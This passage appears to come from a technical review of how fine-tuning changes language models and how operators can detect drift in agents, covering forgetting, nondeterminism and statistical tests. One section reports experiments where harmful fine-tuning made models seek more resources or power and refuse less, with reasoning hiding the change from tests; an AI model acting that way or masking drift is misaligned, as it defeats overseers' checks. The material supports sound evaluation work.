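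The learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, affects how quickly a model loses a behaviour differently from how quickly its underlying representations are damaged. In experiments with an artificial grammar, the number of steps needed to suppress a behaviour was proportional to 1/η, and the number needed to damage the representations was proportional to 1/η². In Luo and colleagues' explanation, training pushes the weights away from the old behaviour in a consistent direction, so they move a distance of about ηt after t steps. The damage comes from random differences between batches of examples, which partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as η√t.

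Suppose a behaviour disappears after 100 steps and the representations fail after 10,000. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour would disappear after 1,000 steps and the representations would fail after 1,000,000. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a much longer period in which behaviour has changed but knowledge hasn't. A constraint that pulled the weights back towards their original values further delayed the damage to the representations, and could prevent it.

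It is not known how long this period lasts in a commercial agent. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two larger code models on particular styles of indentation and string formatting, they found a similar separation only in limited cases. They studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples, and not reinforcement learning, which developers also use heavily.

### Replay keeps the score up, but what about the knowledge?

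Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, taught Mistral-7B to label the sentiment of texts with codes. They tested it on 23 questions from older tasks, chosen because the model had answered all of them correctly beforehand. After plain fine-tuning, its accuracy on these questions averaged 5.43% over eight runs. When they used replay, mixing in examples from the old tasks as a tenth of the training data, it was 97.83%.

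They also tried to protect the old behaviour by constraining each update so that, to a first approximation, it wouldn't increase the error on old examples. One version kept only 7.07% of the old answers, even though its updates satisfied the constraint.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the error is half the squared distance from a point, and every step is at right angles to the line back to that point. To a first approximation, each step leaves the distance unchanged, but it actually increases it slightly. If each step is a tenth as long as the current distance, the error grows by 1% per step and is 3.6 times as large after 128 steps. Replay avoids this because every update also pulls the model back towards its old answers.

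Replay keeps training the model on the old tasks during fine-tuning, so the high score with replay doesn't show that the knowledge survived. The model may never have lost it, or may have kept relearning it. Ma and colleagues leave open whether other prompts or retraining could have recovered the old answers after fine-tuning without replay.

The low score without replay doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because the test required an exact match and counted a correct answer in the wrong form as a failure. On two further sets of old questions, 886 of the 960 answers from the plainly fine-tuned models contained the new sentiment codes. These models had learned to use the codes even on unrelated questions, though they may also have lost knowledge.

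The labels seem to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers taught the same sentiment task with ordinary words as labels instead of codes, accuracy on the two further sets was 99.4% after plain fine-tuning, compared with 3.65% for codes. This would be hard to explain if learning to judge sentiment had erased the old skills. But even with ordinary words, accuracy on the original 23 questions fell to 47.8%, so the codes can't be the whole explanation.

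### When later facts crowd out earlier ones

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a small Qwen3 model 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. After the last fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly if each fact had been taught by repeating the same statement, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

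How well the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught it later facts. In a separate test, they taught it one fact and then ten more. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the ten with repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

The wrong answers suggest that later facts were blocking earlier ones. After training on repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In those cases, 225 of its 327 wrong answers (68.8%) contained something from a fact it had learned later.

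The researchers also tracked how probable the model found a plain statement of each fact, using the measure

retained signal = (ℓ_now − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_learned − ℓ_before)

Each ℓ is the logarithm of the statement's probability, measured before the model learned the fact, just after it did, and now. If ℓ was −40 before, −10 just after and is −19.3 now, the retained signal is 20.7/30, or 69%. The median for the 54 cases was also 69%.

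This doesn't prove that the old facts were still there. A statement can remain fairly probable even if the model can't produce it in any answer, and O'Neill and colleagues say they did not show that the facts could be recovered. Later training on similar statements might also make any statement of that kind more probable, including ones the model never learned.

The model may also have lost some general ability. After it was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Twenty of those questions tested whether it followed a required format, so part of the fall could be a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, but probably not all of it.

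### How much do widely used models lose?

Experiments like these can make forgetting look worse than it is in practice. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, using 12 public benchmarks. The losses were mostly low to moderate, though larger for questions about culture and general knowledge, and usually smaller in bigger models. Training for reasoning often brought large gains in maths and logic.

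They counted questions one by one, because an average can hide losses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right before training and 70 after. If 14 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the average fell by 10 points but the model lost 14 answers. Some of those were lucky guesses the first time. With k options and accuracies of p before and q after, the share expected from luck is

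(1 − p)/(k − 1) × (1 − q)

In this example it is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, or 2 questions, which leaves 12.

Harmon and colleagues warn that even the corrected figure may count as lost some knowledge that the model retains but no longer shows in its answers. When they read individual answers, they found that some models specialised in code or maths had become worse at following instructions. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then add code that repeats the answer. Others gave a number when the test required a letter. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The losses on these benchmarks are real, but some of them come from worse instruction-following rather than lost knowledge.

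There is some evidence that much of the lost ability can be restored without changing the fine-tuned weights. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached an extra network, about 0.13% of the model's size, to models that had become worse at general tasks. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score. Such a small network probably couldn't hold all the missing knowledge. However, the researchers used correctly answered general questions to develop their method, so some of the improvement may have come from those questions.

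### Can reasoning hide what training has changed?

A fine-tuned model can also seem unchanged when it isn't, as in one of Kaplan's experiments. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 questions and answers containing partly harmful medical advice, then tested it for self-interest by checking whether it turned down chances to gain more resources or power than its task required. The model also answered 240 new medical questions.

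The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. A drift of −10 means the model gave the desired answer on self-interest 10 percentage points less often.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
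| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the drift in self-interest became detectable only when 90% of the training answers were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before it answers, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off.

The medical answers also provide some evidence about stored knowledge. At a harmful share of 75%, the same weights gave harmful advice in 42% of answers without reasoning and 2% with it. Reasoning brings in no information from outside, so most of what the model needed to give safe advice must still have been in its weights. (These rates are probably too low, because the model that graded the answers caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful.)

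A little reasoning hid most of the change in a separate run at the 75% share, where self-interest drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of it. At the 100% share, reasoning under the same limit only cut the drift by about half, from 39.8 points to 20.4.

One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence seemed to hide some of the drift, but much less than real reasoning did. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test that explanation directly.

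An operator could test a fine-tuned agent with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and later switch reasoning off to save money. The agent's behaviour would then change, and the operator would blame the new setting rather than the earlier fine-tuning that caused the change.

Merely lowering the reasoning effort is probably less risky, since even 256 tokens hid most of the drift at the 75% share. But some agents set their own reasoning length and sometimes skip reasoning altogether, as Claude Code did on the faulty turns Boris Cherny examined. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, and an operator should also test the exact setting the agent will use.

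Harmless training data can cause drift too. Refusal rates for harmful requests fell after training on correct medical advice only, by 31 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points for Llama. With reasoning on, Qwen's rate fell by 9 points, which could be chance. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and they used only 35 requests.

Kaplan deliberately caused the main drift in two small models, only one of which can reason. The tests used chat questions rather than agent tasks, and most figures for the share of harmful answers came from one training run each. Nobody has yet shown that an ordinary provider update causes a change that reasoning hides, or that reasoning would also hide such a change in a much larger model.

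## How can a real change be told from noise?

An unchanged agent gives different results when it repeats a task, so a difference between one run in March and one in May is weak evidence of drift. An operator has to measure how much the agent varies when nothing has changed, then look for a difference too large for that variation to explain. This usually takes dozens of runs.

### Why do identical requests give different outputs?

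Most of the variation is deliberate, because the server draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, identical requests should give identical outputs, but they often don't.

The reason is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first step rounds the 0.1 away, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes because servers process many users' requests in one batch and split up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Other people's traffic therefore affects the last digits of a model's probabilities, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally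 likely.

Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the engineers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slowed the model down, and a separate speed test took 42 seconds with it and 26 without.

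*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips also changes a model's responses. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

The January 2026 baseline study, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, measured the variation in two small models. Its main measure is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs.

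| Model and prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| gpt-4o-mini, reworded prompt | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same prompt | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reworded prompt | 0.27 | 1.00 |

A perfectly stable model would give one distinct answer in 20 or 30 runs, so it would score 0.05 or 0.03 on this measure rather than 0. Llama was therefore close to stable at temperature 0. The study wrongly treats the score as roughly the chance that a second request gets a different answer. If 16 of 20 answers are identical and the other four are all different, the score is 5/20 = 0.25, but two randomly chosen answers differ 37% of the time.

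The measure counts any change of wording as a difference, even if the meaning is the same. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer is worded differently, so new wording is not a sign of drift. Rewording a prompt can also affect the results, so an auditor should repeat prompts word for word.

### How much do agents vary?

Agents vary more from run to run than single answers do, because each step affects the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks under a range of settings, for 60,000 runs in all. The same agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

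Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation, and it could change how well the agent performed. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An operator who tests at temperature 0 to get cleaner results may therefore be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one in use.

The variation is larger still when the operator has only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored the resulting predictions on flights the agents had never seen. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 points, while the average scores of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When they compared three runs of one agent with three of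 another, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between these agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

A developer who reruns one task three times after an update could easily see worse results even if the update changed nothing.

### Kaplan's procedure

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, developed a procedure for checking whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. Kaplan then adapted it to detect drift in the fine-tuned medical models described in the previous section. It has six steps:

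1. Ask both versions of the model the same questions and compare their answers question by question. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.
2. Ask each version everything twice and compare it with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 versions and settings. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as one would expect by chance.
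3. Change a model on purpose, by a controlled amount, and check that the test detects it. Kaplan used training data with a known share of harmful answers.
4. Score the same answers twice to find out how much noise comes from the judge. Kaplan's judge, another language model, gave the same label 98.5% of the time and caused only 2% to 16% of the variability. More questions would therefore improve the test far more than a better judge would.
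5. Calculate the smallest change the test can reliably detect.
6. If the test finds no change, calculate how large a change it could have missed.

For the fifth step, Kaplan uses

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. The measured difference has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5% level. For the test to detect a true change 80% of the time, that change has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

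With 30 questions per trait, the test could detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, because that model nearly always gave the desired answer. For Llama, the smallest detectable drift was as high as 10.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so lowering that threshold from 10.8 points to 5 would take about 140 questions per trait (30 × (10.8/5)²).

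The sixth step prevents the common mistake of reading "no significant change" as "no change". In one comparison with reasoning off, the measured drift was −4.7 points, with a 90% interval from −9.2 to +0.3. The result isn't significant, but it isn't useful evidence of stability either, because a fall of 9 points would also fit the data. Another comparison, with reasoning on, gave −1.2 points and an interval from −2.9 to +0.9. That result is useful evidence of stability, because it makes a change of more than 3 points unlikely.

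The controlled changes show that the test can detect drift, but not that it measures the size of the drift correctly, because Kaplan knew how much harmful data went into the training but not how much the behaviour ought to change as a result. In the earlier work, Kaplan did predict the sizes of two losses from previous measurements. The test ranked the two losses correctly but measured both at about twice the predicted size, partly because the new questions included harder problems.

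Comparing a model with itself can also make a test look more precise than it is. Kaplan found that an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, and so recommends running all versions on the same server. Someone who tests a commercial agent in March and again in May can't do that, but a baseline collected over several days would at least include some of this variation.

The judge may also add considerable noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, repeated whole runs of two agents and got standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Rescoring fixed runs gave 0.95 and 0.79, so the judge seems to have added about as much noise as the agents did. Each figure comes from only three repetitions. A judge can also change over time, because it is usually a commercial model itself. The safest approach is to keep all the old answers, as Kaplan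 advises, and have the same version of the judge score old and new answers together.

### Why don't paraphrases count as separate evidence?

Kaplan asked each of the 30 questions about self-interest in six wordings and sampled each wording twice, which makes 360 answers per version. These answers are not independent, because a model that reacts oddly to an offer of extra server capacity will probably do so in all six wordings.

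The design effect measures how much this matters. It is the true variance of the result divided by the variance calculated as if all the answers were independent. In Kaplan's comparisons it reached 3.0, so 360 answers gave only about as much information as 120 independent ones. To allow for this, Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions, each with all its wordings, rather than single answers.

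The same applies to agents. Running one task 100 times measures the agent's behaviour on that task precisely, but it can't show whether the agent has changed on others. For judging the agent's work in general, the number of different tasks matters most.

### How can an overall score hide a shift?

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tested the fully harmful version of Qwen on seven traits. Its overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no clear change. But its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. If one of seven equally weighted traits falls by 18 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only 18/7 = 2.6 points.

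An agent's verbosity, decision speed and instruction-following should have separate scores, because opposite changes could cancel out in a combined score, for example if the agent writes more but checks less.

Looking at many scores creates the opposite problem, because some will change by chance. With ten independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. After finding an 18-point fall on questions about self-interest, Kaplan wrote new questions and found a 12-point fall. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick out a trait because its first result was large. An operator who notices one striking change among many measures should repeat the test with new runs before acting on it.

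### Tracking the probability of one token

A full set of questions is too expensive to run every hour. Log-probability tracking, the method used for the hourly checks of 189 endpoints, is a cheap way to find out when a fuller test is worth running. The auditor repeatedly sends the same short prompt and requests a one-token reply. Some providers also return the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the auditor averages them over several requests before and after a given date.

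Chauvin and colleagues measure the difference between the two periods as

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the first period, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the second. Suppose the only tokens are "Hello" and "Hi". In the first period, their average log-probabilities are −0.40 and −1.20, which correspond to probabilities of about 67% and 30%. In the second, they are −0.60 and −0.90, or about 55% and 41%. Then S = (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25.

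A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is more than noise. The auditor puts all the replies from both periods together, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculates S again. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.25 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation. (The survey of real services required much more than this. It ignored any S below 1.0, which means that typical probabilities had to change by a factor of about 2.7.)

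To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They compared the method with two alternatives:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
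| Comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Accuracy is the chance that the method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the main advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. It was also much better at finding small changes. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights. The algebra questions needed about 6% of the weights to be deleted, and the longer replies about half.

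All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute and made far smaller changes to the weights in these tests. The prices also cover only one round of prompts per hour. The comparisons in the table used ten rounds from each period, so an auditor would need ten hours of new data to repeat them.

The biggest limitation is that most providers don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

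### B3IT: a test that needs only the text

B3IT, the method that found eight changes in 23 days, needs only the model's output text. It uses what Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output.

At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break such a tie. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a model update raises one score by 0.01. Its probability becomes

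p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/T))

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to only 50.2%. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at T = 0.001 to almost 100%.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose first output token varies. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three new samples per prompt.

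The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a model used to answer "A" and "B" half the time each and now always answers "A", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. An unchanged model will still give the same answer in all three samples a quarter of the time, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. In the live test, Chauvin and colleagues also required the change to last at least four days.

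On altered models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that needs only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT is more expensive than log-probability tracking but works on more services. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 low-cost endpoints. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first word of the output was not visible. This could be a problem for agents, whose models often use hidden reasoning.

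Both methods can detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. Finding no change is also weak evidence that an agent's behaviour is stable, because both methods bypass its harness, instruction files and saved notes. Neither would have detected the three Claude Code changes of spring 2026.

### What should an operator measure?

An operator needs a fixed set of tasks to find out whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Each task should start in a new session from the same saved copy of the project, with the same instruction file and saved notes. The operator should also record the model ID, harness version and effort setting for every run. Changes within a long session need a different comparison, such as *ContextEcho*'s filler text of the same length.

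| Behaviour | Useful measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Tokens in the final reply; tokens of text between tool calls | A judge's impression of length, when a program can count it |
| Pace | Files read before the first edit; tests run after the last edit; reasoning tokens, if visible | Repeated reading of a file that the agent has lost from its context |
| Adherence | Share of occasions on which a program finds that the agent obeyed a rule | The agent's own report that it obeyed |

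Another simple way to detect a change without a judge is to count how often the agent reaches its token limit before finishing. In Kaplan's experiments, the unmodified Qwen almost never reached it when it reasoned, but a version trained on correct medical advice reached it at least once on 30% of the questions.

Suppose an operator runs 30 tasks twice in March and twice in May. For each task, the operator averages the two runs in each month and subtracts the March average from the May average. On average, the agent reads 1.5 fewer files before its first edit in May, and the changes for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error is 2.5/√30 = 0.46, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to −0.6. The two March runs differ by only 0.1 files. This would be good evidence that the pace changed on these tasks. The smallest change the test could reliably detect is 2.8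 × 0.46 = 1.3 files, so it would often miss a drop of one file.

Detecting a change in instruction-following takes more data because each occasion shows only whether the agent followed the instruction. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 occasions in each period, and more if many of them come from the same session. A rule that applies to every function is therefore easier to monitor than one that applies to every commit, which comes up less often.

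### Rath's Agent Stability Index

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures into one score. These include the similarity of answers, the choice and order of tools, agreement between agents, output length and how often people have to step in. A score of 1 means perfect stability. The method compares later behaviour with an agent's first 20 interactions, calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions, and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

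The often-repeated figures in Rath's paper, including a median onset of drift after 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. They therefore depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't evidence of how quickly real agents drift. The abstract and methods section make clear that the workflows were simulated, but the limitations section describes the data as coming "from enterprise applications in financial services", which may have misled some readers.

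The figure of 73 also depends on how drift is defined. Rath counts onset from when the index falls below 0.85, but the detection rule uses 0.75, and cases are selected for classification at 0.70. A quarter of the onsets came by interaction 52. The first full window after the baseline doesn't end until interaction 70, so the windows for those early onsets must have included part of the baseline.

The index would also be poor at detecting changes in verbosity. Output length makes up only a fifteenth of the total, so even if its score fell from 1 to 0, an index of 0.94 would drop only to 0.87. The length measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. If an agent's replies grow from 100, 200 and 300 tokens to 200, 400 and 600, the standard deviation and the average both double, so the measure stays the same.

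Several of the components are still useful on their own. Operators can use ordinary logs to count how often an agent uses each tool, compare the order of its tool calls, and record how often people correct it. They would have to set their own alarm thresholds from repeated runs of the unchanged agent, because Rath's thresholds are not based on such runs.

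## How can drift be told from a loss of capability?

A lower score after an update can mean that a model has lost an ability, or only that it now handles the test differently. Researchers argued over this in 2023, when a widely shared paper seemed to show that GPT-4 was getting worse. Critics were right that the paper's tests did not demonstrate a loss of ability, though the tests did not rule one out either.

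### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that an automatic checker accepted fell from 52% to 10%.

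Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers tested were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" and 0% by always answering "no". When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, which showed that GPT-4's default answer had changed. In the programming test, the June version had put extra text around its code, and the checker could not run the code with that text included.

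The revised paper adds 500 composite numbers and also scores the code without the extra text.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code as GPT-4 wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Code without the extra text | 52% | 70% |

The June result fits the critics' explanation, because a model that always answered "composite" would score 50% on the revised test. GPT-4 gave that answer 98.7% of the time. (The paper says 99.7%, but the two figures it adds are 49.9% and 48.8%.)

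The March result fits less well. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, an overall score of 84.0% means that it also recognised about 70% of the composites, so it wasn't answering "prime" every time. However, about two-thirds of the composites in the range tested can be recognised by their last digit, because they are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed the easy cases by leaving out numbers with any factor below 30. The March version probably could do the easy checks and guessed at the rest.

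The June version's average reply was 3.9 characters long, down from 638.3 in March, although it was instructed to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap appeared only when the March version reasoned. Because the June version hardly reasoned, we can't tell from its score how well it could have done with reasoning, or whether it had lost the ability to do even the easy checks.

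The programming result is clearer. With the extra text removed, 35 of the June version's 50 programs passed, compared with 26 of the March version's. The improvement could be due to chance, but there is no sign of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues suggested that a decline in instruction-following caused many of the changes. Some of that decline came from strict scoring. When they asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter. Compliance with a ban on saying "sorry" or "as an AI model" fell from 74% to 19%, which is better evidence of a real change.

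### Six checks

An operator who sees an agent fail can change one thing at a time and see whether its performance recovers.

| Check | What recovery supports | What recovery leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the knowledge directly | The model still has the knowledge | Whether the agent uses it while working |
| Repeat the task in a fresh context | Something in the old context caused the failure | Which part of the context it was |
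| Restore the old prompt and effort setting | The new prompt or setting caused the failure | Whether the model has changed too |
| Restate the rule | The agent is able to follow it | Why it had stopped |
| Supply the fact the task needs | The agent was missing that fact | Whether the fact is still in the weights |
| Retrain briefly on a few old examples (open weights only) | The ability was probably still in the weights | Whether the retraining taught it again |

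If an agent recovers an ability, the ability was still available, but failure to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different prompt or better examples might still bring it out. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), which measures how many correct answers a model loses in an update, likewise does not treat a lost answer as proof of erased knowledge.

A rerun can also succeed by chance. An agent that completes a task 70% of the time will succeed on about 70% of reruns after a failure, even if the operator's change has no effect. Each check therefore needs a comparison group of reruns with nothing changed. For the fresh-context check, this means restarting copies of the old session from just before the failure.

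### Asking in more than one way

One failed question is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk club.

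GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the four-question test on 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. An agent whose effort setting has dropped could therefore appear to have forgotten things. The four-question test is strict, though, since one bad answer fails a fact.

Some facts are even harder to elicit. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet ranked it above every wrong answer. A direct test should therefore use several wordings, allow reasoning, and include some multiple-choice questions. A model that passes only the multiple-choice questions can recognise the answer, but this may not help an agent that has to produce it.

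An agent that passes a direct test of its knowledge may still fail to use it, like the agents that recited rules while breaking them. *BlindToChange* (2026), a benchmark about recent events, tests knowledge and its use separately, with direct and indirect questions. A direct question asks about an event, such as the closure of a museum, while an indirect one asks for museums to visit and leaves the agent to discover that one has closed. An operator can do the same with a coding agent by asking it how leap years work and then, in a separate session, giving it a date function to fix.

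If a model's weights are open, researchers can also look for a fact in its internal state. *When Context Changes* (2026) used a simple classifier to read the current value of a variable from the internal state of models that could still answer with an old value. But the classifier learns its own way of reading that state, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Comparing the best runs

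You can't tell from an average score whether an agent has become worse at a task or less dependable. If the operator runs each task many times, two other measures can help. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Suppose an agent scores 90 on its good runs and 70 on its bad runs in March, then 88 and 40 in May. Its aptitude has fallen by only two points, but its unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, has risen from 20 to 48. The agent can still do the work nearly as well as before, but it does so less often.

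*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found that when users revealed a task bit by bit, unreliability rose by 112% and aptitude fell by 16%, according to the summary in *SeDT* (2026). *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same pattern when models could search for documents, but without search, aptitude fell and unreliability stayed level. A fall in aptitude doesn't prove a loss of capability, because every run in such a test may share the same unhelpful prompt or context.

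### What does a fresh context change?

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied models that gave up a correct answer under pressure. They checked that a model correctly answered a factual question worded in two ways. The user then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns. As soon as the model accepted it, the researchers saved the conversation, then asked the question again in separate copies with different histories.

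Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gave these results in 46 such conversations:

- With the full history, it answered correctly in 16.
- When the researchers removed the pressure but kept the original question and the model's correct answer, it answered correctly in 23.
- With a neutral history that contained neither the pressure nor the earlier answer, it answered correctly in 42.

The model clearly still had the knowledge in most cases. The middle result is odd, because the model gave the right answer only half the time even though it was in the context. Perhaps the final question's instruction to disregard earlier claims led the model to disregard its own answer too. Something in the history besides pressure also mattered, and a completely fresh context would not have revealed this.

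A failed answer also didn't always mean the model still accepted the falsehood. Across five models and 126 conversations with the full history, 68 answers were correct, 20 repeated the false claim, and the model hedged or declined to answer in 36 conversations.

Starting a new session doesn't help every model. In 87 conversations, larger models hosted by outside companies gave 79 correct answers with the old history and 75 without it. If an agent does no better in a new session, that doesn't prove it has lost an ability, because the instruction files, the settings or the service may be the cause.

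### Old settings, restated rules and supplied facts

Restoring the old prompt and effort setting is the natural way to test for a change like the one in Claude Code's default effort. But if the model has changed, the old prompt may no longer suit it. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with a question-answering agent whose software required replies in a particular format. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version had found the right answer but the software couldn't read it, so much of the improvement may have come from formatting rather than a new ability. If the old prompt fails, the operator should therefore also try one written for the new model.

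How the operator restates a rule also matters. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes software that blocks tool calls that break a rule and warns the model. After a warning, the models repeated the blocked call in at most about 4% of cases, depending on the type of rule. This shows they could respond to a specific correction, although dropping a forbidden call is easier than finding the right one.

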